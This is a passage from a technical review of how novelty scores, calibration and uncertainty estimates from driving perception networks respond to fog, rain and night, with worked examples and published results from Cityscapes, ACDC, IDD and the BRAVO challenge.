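CLIP's features handled rain better. The one-class support vector machine did best, accepting 14% of the rain images. People often mention wet streets or recent rain in captions, so CLIP may have learned to represent these conditions to match images with their captions.

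### Scores taken from the segmentation network

A separate feature extractor takes up computing time, so it would be convenient if the perception network's own features and outputs revealed the weather. Keser and colleagues tried seven scores of this kind on a DeepLabv3+ network with a ResNet-50 backbone, trained on Cityscapes. One was the energy score:

E(x) = −log Σ_c exp(f_c(x))

Here f_c(x) is the network's raw output for class c, before it converts the outputs into probabilities. Large outputs give a low energy, which should indicate a familiar image.

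On thick artificial fog, energy had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance, and accepted 99% of the foggy images. Four other scores based on the class outputs had AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.69. A nearest-neighbour score, which measures the distance from an image's feature vector to the closest training vectors, had an AUROC of 0.57. On artificial rain its AUROC was 0.42, so it tended to rate rainy images as more familiar than clear ones. A segmentation network has outputs for every pixel, so these results also depend on how the pixel values are combined into one score.

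GradNorm was the exception, with an AUROC of 0.98 on the same fog and 0.99 on the artificial rain. It calculates how strongly the network's weights would have to change to make all classes equally likely, and familiar images usually require a larger change. In the last layer, this quantity is the overall strength of the features multiplied by the distance of the output from an even split between classes. Energy does not measure feature strength directly. Fog lowers contrast, which probably weakens the features even when the predicted class stays the same.

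GradNorm thus did almost as well as Grounding DINO with a flow, which had an AUROC of 1.00 on both tests. However, the only bad weather the researchers tested GradNorm on was artificial fog and rain. It could perform quite differently on real night images, because headlamps and street lights add strong contrasts. It also requires access to the perception network's weights, which a supplier may keep secret.

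### How supervised training can discard the weather

The nearest-neighbour score and the Grounding DINO scores rest on the same idea, yet one was barely better than chance in thick fog and the best of the others was perfect. Two recent papers offer an explanation. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, start from an idealised description of supervised learning, in which training minimises

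L = I(x; z) − β · I(z; y)

The input is x, the network's internal features are z, and the label is y. Mutual information, I, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Training keeps whatever helps predict the label and discards the rest, and β sets the balance between the two.

Yang and colleagues divide the input into class features, which determine the label, and domain features, which show what kind of image it is, and assume that the two are independent. If all the training images belong to the same domain, the domain features do not help predict the label. For example, the fact that pictures were taken by satellite does not help a network sort them into forests and rivers. Keeping any information about the domain features therefore raises the first term of L without improving the second, and Yang and colleagues prove that the best possible z contains no information about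 the domain.

Real networks don't compress their inputs so completely. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to partial loss of information. They infer this loss from how badly the scores perform, and acknowledge that their experiments don't measure it directly.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loss geometrically. The average feature vectors of C classes differ along at most C − 1 directions, and training concentrates the features in those directions. The ResNet-50 networks tested had 2,048 features, but on six of eight datasets the effective number of dimensions was close to the number of classes. An unfamiliar kind of image differs mainly in the remaining directions, where the trained network's features hardly vary. As a result, neither the distances between feature vectors nor the network's class outputs change much when such an image appears.

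Their experiments compared each training set with very different images, such as handwritten digits and photographs of textures. They define FPR95 the other way round, as the share of normal images that a score flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the foreign ones. FPR95 was 52.69% for energy on the trained ResNet-50 and 25.55% for a distance score on the same network. The distance score on DINOv2 features, without further training, had an FPR95 of 1.09%. Yang and colleagues then trained the ResNet-50 to also predict the part of DINOv2's features that does not separate the classes. This lowered the distance score's FPR95 to 13.94% and added no computation after training.

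None of this was tested on driving. The eight datasets contain tissue samples, satellite images, food, clothing, rocks, yoga poses and waste, and the eleven in the 2025 paper are similar. The networks assigned one label to each whole image. DINOv2 separated these different kinds of image almost perfectly but was among the weakest extractors at separating bad weather from clear, so results on one task do not carry over to the other.

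The theory fits driving only in part. Training on Cityscapes gives a network little pressure to encode daylight or clear air, because nearly every training image has both. But fog also blurs the outlines and colours that distinguish a pedestrian from a wall, so the weather and the class features are not independent. The GradNorm result also comes from the same segmentation network on which energy and nearest neighbours failed, so that network must retain some trace of the fog that GradNorm can measure.

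### One score for different kinds of novelty

A high novelty score does not show what has changed. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that this is true of any single-number score. If different images can receive the same score, different collections of images can have the same distribution of scores, and no threshold can then tell them apart. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures of animals and vehicles, common scores separated each kind of altered or foreign image from the normal ones, but the scores for the different kinds overlapped heavily.

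How a car should respond to a high novelty score depends on the cause. Dense fog calls for a lower speed and a dirty lens needs cleaning, but an unfamiliar street may need no response. Grounding DINO with a flow had an FPR95 of zero both on thick artificial fog and on IDD's images of Indian streets, most of which were taken in ordinary daylight. A threshold on this score would therefore trigger the same warning in both cases.

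### Keeping only the most familiar images

Keser and colleagues also tested whether leaving out unfamiliar images improves segmentation. They trained three versions of DeepLabv3+ on Cityscapes and ran them on IDD. They ranked the IDD images by log p, using Grounding DINO and a flow fitted to Cityscapes, and measured mIoU on the most familiar ones.

| IDD images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
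|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.58 | 45.85 | 34.22 |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.73 | 46.81 | 35.40 |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.86 | 48.35 | 36.59 |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.38 | 50.52 | 38.36 |

The mIoU rose at every step for all three networks, and by 5.8 points in total for the ResNet-50 version. So within IDD, the networks do better on images that resemble Cityscapes. The score doesn't use the segmentation network, so the same ranking worked for all three. However, the familiar images may also show easier scenes, such as wide paved roads with little traffic, and the experiment can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of easier scenes.

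Mean accuracy, the average share of each class's pixels that the network labels correctly, improved less than mIoU. It rose from 62.84% to 65.19% for ResNet-50, but fell slightly in the last step for the other two networks. Unlike mean accuracy, mIoU also penalises pixels wrongly added to a class. Much of the mIoU gain therefore seems to come from fewer such errors, and less of it from finding more of the people, cars and roads.

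A monitor with an ordinary threshold could not have produced these gains. Because the score separates IDD from Cityscapes perfectly, a threshold that accepts 95% of Cityscapes images would reject nearly every Indian image. Engineers would have to set a new threshold using Indian images. The experiment also leaves out what happens to the rejected images. In their preprint, Keser and colleagues compare this omission to assuming that both the handover and the backup driver are completely reliable. At the strictest setting, that driver would take over for three quarters of the images.

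Neither the published paper nor the preprint's appendix compares the ranking with other ways of choosing images. A random 25% should give about the same mIoU as the full set, 43.58% for ResNet-50, and repeated random draws would show how much the mIoU varies by chance. An ideal ranking, which uses the correct labels to keep the images with the fewest errors, would give the largest possible gain. If the ideal ranking reached 60% mIoU, the novelty score's gain would be about a third of the largest possible, and if it reached only 52%, more than two thirds.

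The most useful comparison would be with a ranking by the segmentation network's own confidence, which takes almost no computation. If keeping the 25% most confident images raised mIoU to 52%, there would be little reason to run a second large network to choose them.

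## Does a network lose confidence when weather or darkness makes it wrong?

A segmentation network calculates a probability for every class at each pixel before it picks one, so an uncertainty score based on these probabilities takes very little extra computation. The network's confidence usually falls where fog or darkness causes errors, but often by too little for the score to be a good monitor.

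### Three scores for one pixel

Consider a pixel on the pedestrian in the dark coat, and a network with only three classes. The network produces a raw output z_c for each class c and turns the outputs into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(z_k)

The largest of these is the maximum softmax probability, and subtracting it from 1 gives an uncertainty score. Entropy takes all the classes into account:

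H = −Σ_c p_c · ln p_c

With three classes, H ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to ln 3 ≈ 1.10, when they share it equally.

| Image | Raw outputs (person, wall, road) | Label | Maximum softmax probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 4, 2, 1 | Person | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Night, low confidence | 1, 1.5, 2 | Road | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| Night, high confidence | 0, 1, 6 | Road | 0.99 | 0.06 |

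Both night labels are wrong. In the second row, confidence drops along with accuracy, as intended. In the third row, the wrong label has higher confidence than the correct daytime one, so any threshold that flags the error also flags the correct pixel. Entropy rarely helps where maximum softmax fails. De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023) tried both in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* and found no significant difference.

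Another kind of score measures disagreement. Engineers train several copies of a network from different random starting points (an ensemble), or run one network several times while randomly switching off some of its units (Monte Carlo dropout). They average the probabilities and calculate

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of the individual H values

Suppose four networks choose between person and road. If all four give each class 50%, the average prediction and each network's own prediction have an entropy of 0.69. Disagreement is the difference between the entropy of the average and the average entropy of the networks, so here it is 0. If two networks give 99% to person and the other two give 99% to road, the average is still 50/50, but each network's entropy is only 0.06, so the disagreement is 0.64. The first pattern is typical when an image lacks the information needed to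 choose, and the second is typical when an image is unlike the training images. Much of the error at night seems to come from missing information, so disagreement alone could miss it. If all four networks give 99% to road, all these scores are close to zero, even if the correct class is person.

Ensembles generally give better uncertainty scores than dropout. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which presents a software library, compares ensembles of four networks with ten dropout passes on MUAD, a dataset of synthetic driving scenes. Ordinary ensembles did best on most measures, but they need four times the memory and computation of one network.

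### From two million pixels to one number

A Cityscapes image has about two million pixels, but a monitor usually needs a single score for the whole image, so most researchers average the pixels' uncertainty scores. Suppose a pedestrian covers 4,000 pixels, or 0.2% of the image, and the uncertainty there rises from 0.05 to 0.9. The average rises by only 0.0017. If the next street has more bicycles and bare branches, an extra 3% of the image might lie along outlines, where uncertainty is 0.4 instead of 0.05. That raises the average by 0.0105, about six times as much, although nothing dangerous has happened.

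*Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) compares the alternatives on ten datasets, most of them medical or biological. One averages uncertainty over the most uncertain patch of the image, which would pick out the pedestrian. Another averages only the pixels whose uncertainty is above a fixed threshold, but this score can fall when uncertainty rises. With a threshold of 0.5, two pixels with uncertainties of 0.9 and 0.4 score 0.9, because only the first counts. If the second rises to 0.6, both count and the score drops to 0.75.

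They also proposed scores that measure where the uncertainty is, such as how much of it lies along edges. In their one driving test, they trained the networks on images from a video game and used Cityscapes as the shifted data. Total uncertainty was already high on the game images, but it was concentrated in places such as the front of the car carrying the camera. On Cityscapes it was more spread out. An edge-based score separated the two sets well.

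No single method was best on every dataset. Guarino and colleagues recommend fitting a Gaussian mixture to several scores at once and flagging images with an unusual combination. Averaging should work better for dense fog than for one badly lit pedestrian, because fog affects most of the image, but they didn't test any weather conditions.

### Networks from clear German streets, tested in India and in bad weather

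In 2023, de Jorge and colleagues published the first systematic test of accuracy and uncertainty together in modern segmentation networks under real domain shifts. They took networks trained on Cityscapes and ran them without retraining on IDD's Indian streets and on ACDC, counting only the 19 Cityscapes classes. The older networks were built on ResNets with 18, 50 or 101 layers. The newer ones were three families of transformers (SETR, Segmenter and SegFormer) and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers.

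Segmentation error here is 100 minus a network's mIoU, expressed as a multiple of the lowest error on Cityscapes. From Cityscapes to ACDC, it roughly doubled for the newer networks and tripled for the ResNets. Calibration error, expressed in the same way, rose about 40-fold for all of them.

The factor of 40 is so large partly because the ECE on Cityscapes is so small. An appendix lists the raw ECE for four of the designs, each trained in two ways. It was 0.65 to 1.93% on Cityscapes, 4.1 to 6.5% on IDD and 18.4 to 21.4% on ACDC. Each network's ECE was 11 to 30 times higher on ACDC than on Cityscapes. The ACDC errors are also large in absolute terms. With a gap of 20 points, a network with an average confidence of 90% labels only about 70% of the pixels correctly.

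On ACDC, a more accurate network was not better calibrated. A ResNet-50 with an mIoU of 46.7% had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 19.6%, and a newer ConvNeXt with an mIoU of 60.6% had an ECE of 20.1%. Both networks' confidence exceeded their accuracy by about the same amount.

Even overstated confidence can be useful if it is lower on wrong pixels than on correct ones. To test this, the researchers sorted the pixels by confidence, rejected the least confident first, and plotted the accuracy of the rest. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) compares the area under this curve with two others:

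PRR = (A_network − A_random) / (A_oracle − A_random)

A_random is the area from rejecting pixels in random order, and A_oracle is the area from rejecting all the wrong pixels first. If the areas are 0.92 for the network, 0.80 for random order and 0.95 for the oracle, the PRR is (0.92 − 0.80)/(0.95 − 0.80), or 80%. This correction prevents a network from getting a high PRR just because it makes few mistakes.

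On Cityscapes, the ResNets had a higher PRR than the newer networks. On ACDC, the newer networks had both a higher PRR and a higher mIoU. Among the ResNets, however, the more accurate ones had a lower PRR on the shifted images. An engineer who compared error detection only on clear images would therefore have picked the family that was worse at it in bad weather.

The researchers also averaged the confidence over each image and tested whether this average separated Cityscapes from IDD and ACDC. More accurate networks were worse at separating them, and a small ResNet-18 was best. The AUROC ranged from roughly 0.4 to nearly 1, where a value below 0.5 means a network tended to be more confident on the shifted images than on the familiar ones. A low AUROC isn't always a fault, since high confidence is justified when a network still labels a snowy street correctly.

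### Why one temperature is not enough

Temperature scaling is the usual remedy for overconfidence. It divides all the raw outputs by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p_c = exp(z_c / T) / Σₖ exp(z_k / T)

A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together without changing the predicted class. Engineers choose the T that assigns the highest likelihood to the correct labels in a validation set. For the pixel in the last row of the first table, whose raw outputs are 0, 1 and 6, a T of 1.2 lowers the confidence from 0.99 to 0.98, and a T of 3 lowers it to 0.76.

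De Jorge and colleagues fitted the temperature T on Cityscapes. Calibration improved somewhat for all the networks, but calibration error on IDD and ACDC remained far larger than on Cityscapes. This is expected because the networks were already well calibrated on Cityscapes. The best T for those images therefore makes only a small correction, and night images need a much larger one. A T chosen for night would make the network underconfident by day.

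They then sorted the validation images into 16 clusters by their features and gave each cluster its own T. This helped little unless the validation set included images from the test conditions. If the validation set contains only Cityscapes images, a night image is still matched to a cluster of daytime images.

Local temperature scaling worked better. A small additional network takes the image and the raw outputs and predicts a separate T for every pixel. Trained on Cityscapes alone, it clearly reduced the ECE on ACDC, and for some networks it beat a single T fitted on ACDC images. It also raised the PRR on ACDC sharply, which means that low confidence became a better indicator of wrong pixels.

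The method works on unfamiliar images because it assigns them higher temperatures. Even clear images contain dark corners and blurred distant objects, and the small network may learn from these which kinds of regions cause errors. Two further results fit this explanation. On ACDC, a version given only the image did better than one given only the raw outputs, whereas on Cityscapes the raw outputs mattered more. When the researchers added IDD and ACDC to the training images, calibration improved further on those two datasets but got worse on Cityscapes.

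Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), however, write in *DA-Cal* that a temperature map learned from one kind of image often works poorly on another. Their method also trains the temperature network on unlabelled images from the new conditions. This significantly improved calibration there, but engineers have to collect the images beforehand.

An ECE pooled over all weather can also hide poor calibration in individual conditions, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. De Jorge and colleagues prove that improving calibration on two sets of images separately can make it worse on the combined set. Suppose the confidence is 10 points too high on night images and 10 points too low on an equal number of clear ones, and all the images fall in the same confidence group. The pooled ECE is zero. If a new temperature for each set leaves both 5 points too high, each set is better calibrated, but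 the pooled ECE rises to 5%.

### Newer networks and the BRAVO challenge

The largest newer test is the 2024 BRAVO challenge, which received nearly 100 submissions. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024) explain in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* that networks in the main track could train only on Cityscapes. The test images came from ACDC and other sets, including Cityscapes images with artificially added light flares or raindrops on the lens.

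The winning method in *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman, 2024) adds a single linear layer to DINOv2 and trains the whole network on Cityscapes. The team also tried Mask2Former's more elaborate output stage, and DeiT III, a small transformer pre-trained only on ImageNet. The table covers some of their networks and other entries. AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct pixels from wrong ones. The last column gives the share of wrong pixels that a confidence threshold accepts when it accepts 95% of the correct ones.

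| Network | mIoU (%) | ECE (%) | AUROC | Wrong pixels accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-L, linear layer | 75.9 | 1.7 | 0.92 | 37.8 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g, Mask2Former output stage | 78.2 | 5.0 | 0.88 | 63.6 |
| DeiT III, linear layer | 44.9 | 1.7 | 0.89 | 54.2 |
| Ensemble of two networks | 73.8 | 38.6 | 0.93 | 36.9 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 73.9 | 52.7 | 0.93 | 34.7 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 67.4 | 30.7 | 0.77 | 71.9 |

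These are averages over ACDC and the altered Cityscapes images, so calibration on ACDC alone could be worse. On ACDC alone, the organisers' combined score for accuracy and confidence was 69.4 for the DINOv2 network in the first row, 66.4 for the two-network ensemble, 58.8 for DeiT III and 45.5 for SegFormer-B5.

An ECE of 1.7% suggests that the large calibration errors of 2023 are avoidable. Large training sets can't fully explain the low ECE, since DeiT III was as well calibrated with far less data, though it made many more mistakes. Kerssies and colleagues did no recalibration and call for further investigation of the low values. The linear layer may contribute, because replacing it with Mask2Former's output stage gave the highest mIoU but worse confidence estimates. Similarly, in earlier tests by De Jorge and colleagues, Mask2Former had the best mIoU on all three datasets, but its PRR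 on ACDC was much lower than that of other networks.

Good calibration still leaves many errors undetected. Even in the best rows of the table, a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of the correct pixels also accepts more than a third of the wrong ones.

The ensembles separated correct pixels from wrong ones about as well as the best DINOv2 networks, yet their ECE was very high. This probably comes from how Smith and Ferrie combined the scores. They applied a softmax to each network's outputs and averaged the results. Mask2Former's class scores already lie roughly between 0 and 1, so even when one class scores 1 and the other eighteen score 0, the softmax gives the winning class a confidence of only e/(e + 18), or 0.13. In the two-network ensemble, averaging this with a confidence of 0.97 from HMSA gives 0.55. The three-network ensemble has two versions of Mask2Former, so its average is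 0.41. If 94% of the pixels are correct, confidence falls below accuracy by 39 and 53 points, almost exactly the reported ECE values. A single temperature or a simple rescaling could remove most of that error.

SegFormer-B5's result may have a similar cause. De Jorge and colleagues measured an ECE of about 21% for the same design on ACDC alone, which should be harder than the BRAVO average. Another BRAVO entry, built on the slightly smaller SegFormer-B4, had an ECE of only 4.8%.

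In a second track, participants could train on more varied data by adding datasets such as BDD100K and IDD. Surprisingly, Vu and colleagues report no improvement over Cityscapes alone, although the entries also used different networks, so this isn't a clean comparison of the data. Across all submissions, combined scores in fog, rain and snow correlated closely with one another (0.92 to 0.97) but less closely with scores at night (0.72 to 0.80). A network chosen for its results in rain may therefore be a poor choice after dark. The challenge continued in 2025 with an additional track for training on synthetic images, according to the UNCV workshop's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025) page.

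*Semantic Prism* (2026) reports results only for ACDC, using its 406 validation images and networks trained on Cityscapes. The ECE was 10.6% for SegFormer-B0, 12.1% for the diffusion-based DDPS-B0 and 8.5% for the new network. All three had an mIoU between 46 and 49%. These calibration errors are about half those of 2023, but SegFormer-B0 is an old design, so the difference may come from the smaller images or the training rather than from progress. The AUROC for finding wrong pixels was 0.84 for SegFormer-B0 and 0.82 for DDPS-B0. For the new network, it was 0.89 with maximum softmax and 0.91 with a specially designed uncertainty score. Some errors still had high confidence and a low uncertainty score.

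### How confidence changes as fog thickens

*The Impact of CutMix on Reliability and Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf and Ulrich, 2026) tested six Cityscapes networks on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds artificial fog to the same streets at three densities. For a DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet-101, the ECE was 3.4% in clear air, then 4.6%, 7.2% and 10.7% as the fog thickened. The ECE rose with fog density in five of the six networks. In the smallest, SegFormer-B0, it rose to 6.0% in thin fog and then fell to 3.6% in the thickest, although mIoU fell by almost 19 points overall.

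The ranking of pixels within an image held up much better. In clear air, 80% of the ResNet-101 network's wrong pixels were in the more uncertain half of their image, and in the thickest fog 82% were. Random scores would give 50%. Each image is split at its own median uncertainty, so half its pixels count as uncertain in any weather. The result therefore shows that uncertainty still helps locate errors within a foggy image, but not that foggy images get higher uncertainty scores overall.

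A monitor with a fixed threshold needs scores that mean the same thing from one image to the next. *Trusting Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2024) tests entropy and several dropout scores on data that includes 50 night images from Zurich. It reports that the scale of these scores can vary considerably between networks, and even between images when the network is the same. A threshold that suits one image may therefore flag far too much or too little of the next.

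Landgraf and Ulrich also found that CutMix, a training method that pastes patches of one training image into another, lowered the ECE in the thickest fog for all six networks. For the DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet-152, the ECE fell from 12.0% to 7.4%. CutMix adds no computation in the car.

No method of combining several predictions is consistently best. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) evaluates test-time augmentation, which averages predictions for altered copies of the same image. This method gave the best mIoU in both artificial rain and artificial fog. Its calibration was also the best in rain, but its calibration and uncertainty scores became notably worse in fog. A sub-ensemble, which duplicates only the last part of the network, gave the best uncertainty scores in fog.

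Two of the 2023 findings therefore need qualifying. Calibration still tends to deteriorate in bad weather, but a simple network built on DINOv2 can largely avoid this. The Mask2Former results show that accuracy and good confidence are still separate qualities, though the best DINOv2 networks have both. The newer tests don't repeat the comparison of whole images. The closest evidence is Keser and colleagues' earlier finding that most output-based scores were poor at recognising even thick artificial fog.

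### Regions that people can't read

In some parts of a dark or foggy image, even a person can't tell what is there. An ideal network would have low confidence in exactly those regions, and Sakaridis and colleagues designed an evaluation for ACDC that rewards this. It uses annotators' marks showing which pixels are hard to read. Those pixels still have correct labels.

The network supplies a label and a confidence for every pixel. Pixels with a confidence below a threshold count as declared unreadable, and the score for each class is

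UIoU = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI)

TI is the number of unreadable pixels that the network correctly marked as unreadable, and FI is the number of readable pixels that it wrongly marked as unreadable. The other terms are the same as in ordinary intersection over union. The final measure, AUIoU, averages this score over the classes and over many thresholds between 0 and 1.

Suppose a pedestrian covers 100 pixels, of which 25 are unreadable. The network labels 70 correctly, misses 30, including all 25 unreadable ones, and labels no other pixels as pedestrian. The ordinary score is 70/100. If the network has low confidence only on the 25 unreadable pixels, the score rises to 95/100. If it instead has low confidence on 25 readable pixels that it labelled correctly, the score falls to 45/100.

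Sakaridis and colleagues tested three networks trained on ACDC itself. DeepLabv3+ scored 70.0% when they set its confidence to 100% everywhere, but 67.8% with its own maximum softmax probabilities. When they used the annotators' marks as a perfect confidence map, it scored 73.3%. The perfect map helped most at night, raising the score from 59.2% to 67.1%, and added only 1.5 points in rain and snow. A separate network trained on the marks also scored below constant confidence, at 52.0% compared with 53.0%.

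The researchers conclude that softmax is a poor stand-in for confidence, but part of the loss comes from how AUIoU is calculated. A readable pixel with a correct label and a confidence of 0.8 counts as wrongly declared unreadable at every threshold above 0.8, or a fifth of the thresholds. Even a perfectly calibrated network would lose points for this. A monitor also needs the network to have low confidence on readable pixels it gets wrong, and AUIoU gives little credit for that. A high AUIoU therefore means that the confidence map resembles the annotators' marks, and is only indirect evidence that the map finds errors.

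### A missed object has no confidence

A segmentation network gives every pixel a confidence score, including the pixels of a pedestrian it has missed, but an object detector scores only the boxes it draws. If it draws no box around the pedestrian, it produces no score to compare with a threshold.

A monitor that averages the confidence of the boxes can therefore give a higher score when the detector misses more objects. Suppose a detector finds all five cars on a clear street, with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50. The average is 0.75. At night it finds only the two nearest cars, with confidences of 0.93 and 0.87, and the average rises to 0.90 even though it missed the other three. For the same reason, the YOLO detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested could stay well calibrated on ACDC despite missing many objects.

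Most detectors calculate scores even for places where they draw no box, and a monitor could use them. But these scores are low on an empty road as well as on a missed pedestrian. Engineers can also lower the threshold for drawing a box, which recovers some faint objects but adds more false detections. Neither approach helps when the detector responds no more strongly to a pedestrian than to the dark road behind.

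A detector can be very confident in a box with the wrong label. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows a night scene from ACDC in which Faster R-CNN labels a train as a bus with a confidence of 0.999. The box itself is accurate, and its intersection over union with the train's ground-truth box is 0.917. Recalibration based on confidence alone couldn't single out this error, because lowering 0.999 to 0.7 would also lower the confidence of every correct box with that score.

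## Do novelty scores follow perception error or only visual difference?

Suppose engineers test a monitor on 100 day images and 100 night images. The car's perception network fails, meaning it makes a serious mistake, on 10 of the day images and 40 of the night images. The monitor gives every night image a novelty score of 1 and every day image a score of 0, so its AUROC for recognising night is 1.0, the best possible.

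The novelty score's AUROC for recognising failures is lower. This AUROC is the average over the 7,500 pairs that match each of the 50 failures with each of the 150 other images. A pair counts as 1 if the failure has the higher score, ½ if the scores are equal and 0 otherwise.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Night failure, correct day image | 40 × 90 = 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Night failure, correct night image | 40 × 60 = 2,400 | 1,200 |
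| Day failure, correct day image | 10 × 90 = 900 | 450 |
| Day failure, correct night image | 10 × 60 = 600 | 0 |

The AUROC is 5,250/7,500, or 0.70. If a better network fails on only 10 of the night images, the 20 failures and 180 other images form 3,600 pairs. The failure has the higher score in 900 of them, an equal score in 1,800 and a lower score in 900, so the AUROC is (900 + 1,800/2)/3,600 = 0.5, no better than chance. The AUROC for detecting night is still 1.0, because neither the images nor their scores have changed.

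Even the 0.70 depends entirely on night being harder than day. All the night images have the same score, so the monitor can't separate the 40 failures from the other 60. Real novelty scores vary between night images, but that variation may be unrelated to the network's errors.

### Reconstruction quality and lost accuracy

An early test on street images came from Löhdefink, Fehrling and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception*. They trained a segmentation network and an autoencoder on the same images. An autoencoder usually reconstructs unfamiliar images less well, and it needs no labels, so it can run in the car. The researchers measured the quality of each reconstruction by its peak signal-to-noise ratio:

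PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixel values, which range from 0 to 255. An autoencoder trained on Cityscapes averaged 29.55 dB on its training images, or a typical error of about 8 levels per pixel. On KITTI it averaged 20.13 dB, or about 25 levels.

Any dataset contains a few odd images, so Löhdefink and colleagues judged whole batches. They made one histogram of PSNR values for the training images and another for the new images, then calculated the earth mover's distance between them, which they call the domain mismatch. This distance is the least work needed to turn one histogram into the other, where work is the share of images moved times how far they move in decibels. If every new image scores 8 dB lower than a matching training image, the distance is 8 dB.

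They then compared the mismatch with the drop in mIoU relative to the training images. One pair of networks was trained on Cityscapes and another on BDD100K.

| Images | Mismatch, trained on Cityscapes (dB) | mIoU loss (points) | Mismatch, trained on BDD100K (dB) | mIoU loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes training | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 8.3 |
| Cityscapes validation | 1.31 | 14.5 | 0.74 | 9.9 |
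| BDD100K training | 8.53 | 58.1 | 0 | 0 |
| BDD100K validation | 8.29 | 54.5 | 0.51 | 4.8 |
| KITTI | 9.41 | 30.1 | 3.77 | 9.7 |

To measure how well the two orders agree, the researchers used Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

A pair of datasets agrees if the one with the larger mismatch also has the larger mIoU loss. Five datasets form ten pairs. For the networks trained on Cityscapes, eight pairs agree and two disagree, so τ is 0.6. For those trained on BDD100K, nine agree and one disagrees, so τ is 0.8. Löhdefink and colleagues call this a strong correlation.

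Both disagreements for Cityscapes involve KITTI. KITTI had the largest mismatch, 9.41 dB, but the network lost only 30.1 points of mIoU there. The network lost 54.5 points on BDD100K's validation images, where the mismatch was 8.29 dB. KITTI shows a German city by day, as Cityscapes does, but with a different camera and image format. BDD100K adds American streets, night and varied weather. A change of camera probably affects an autoencoder more than a segmentation network, because the autoencoder has to reproduce every texture and colour, while the segmentation network only has to recognise the road and the cars. The researchers also conclude that reconstruction is more sensitive to domain shift than segmentation is.

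Five datasets are very few for a rank correlation. If the order were random, τ would be at least 0.6 about 12% of the time and at least 0.8 about 4% of the time. The training set also ranks first in both rankings by definition, because its mismatch and loss are both zero. Without it, τ falls to 0.33 for Cityscapes, which a random order would match or exceed about 38% of the time, and to 0.67 for BDD100K, which a random order would match or exceed about 17% of the time.

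The earth mover's distance gave no information beyond the average PSNR in this test. In all eight comparisons between different sets of images, it matched the drop in average PSNR to within about 0.01 dB. This happens when the whole histogram moves in one direction. The two measures would differ if, for example, half the new images were easier to reconstruct than the training images and half were harder.

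### The order below the threshold

In response to the KITTI result, Löhdefink and colleagues propose a threshold of twice the validation set's mismatch. Below it, they expect mismatches and losses to rank in the same order. Above it, the images are clearly unlike the training images, and the order no longer matters because the loss will be unacceptable anyway.

For Cityscapes, only two of the five datasets, the training and validation sets, fall below the 2.62 dB threshold. That leaves one pair to compare, and it agrees with the claim almost automatically because networks usually do best on the images they were trained on. The Cityscapes results therefore can't test the claim.

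For BDD100K the threshold is 1.02 dB, which leaves four of the five datasets, and all six pairs of these agree. Without the training set, three datasets remain, and a random order would rank them correctly one time in six. Two of the three are the training and validation parts of Cityscapes, whose mismatches differ by only 0.06 dB. The researchers chose the threshold after seeing these results, so it would need confirmation on other datasets.

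The claim about datasets above the threshold has weaker support. The network trained on BDD100K lost 9.7 points on KITTI, which is far above the threshold, and 9.9 points on Cityscapes' validation images, which are below it. A monitor using this threshold would raise an alarm for KITTI and accept Cityscapes, even though the losses are nearly the same. The network trained on Cityscapes lost at least 30 points on every dataset above the threshold, so a large mismatch can warn of a serious loss of accuracy. However, the number of decibels doesn't show how large the loss is.

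### Judging monitors by the errors they catch

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers often test monitors against the wrong target. They define a network's model scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct. An ideal monitor accepts every input in that scope and rejects all others, regardless of how closely an input resembles the training images.

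A novelty monitor makes the system less available when it rejects an unfamiliar image that the network labelled correctly, and less safe when it accepts a familiar image that the network got wrong. Guérin and colleagues add that nobody can say exactly when an image becomes unfamiliar. When they brightened small photographs step by step, a network lost about 13 percentage points of accuracy at one level but still labelled more than 80% of the pictures correctly. Whether those pictures count as "out of distribution" is subjective, but anyone with the labels can check whether the network classified them correctly.

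To find out how much this matters, the researchers simulated a perfect novelty detector by using the dataset each image came from to identify unfamiliar images. They tested it on 27 combinations of familiar and unfamiliar images, with two networks each. The unfamiliar images either showed new kinds of object or were familiar pictures that they had brightened, blurred, pixelated or altered with an adversarial attack, a small change designed to fool a network. Even for new kinds of object, which the network can't label correctly, the perfect detector caught less than 93% of all errors in the median test, because the rest occurred on familiar images. For altered pictures, it caught a smaller share of errors and also rejected many pictures that the network had labelled correctly.

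The perfect night detector in the example above has the same problem. It catches 40 of the 50 failures, and 60 of its 100 alarms are false. The share of failures it catches also depends on how often the car drives at night. With 900 day images, 100 night images and the same failure rates, the detector catches only 40 of 130 failures (31%).

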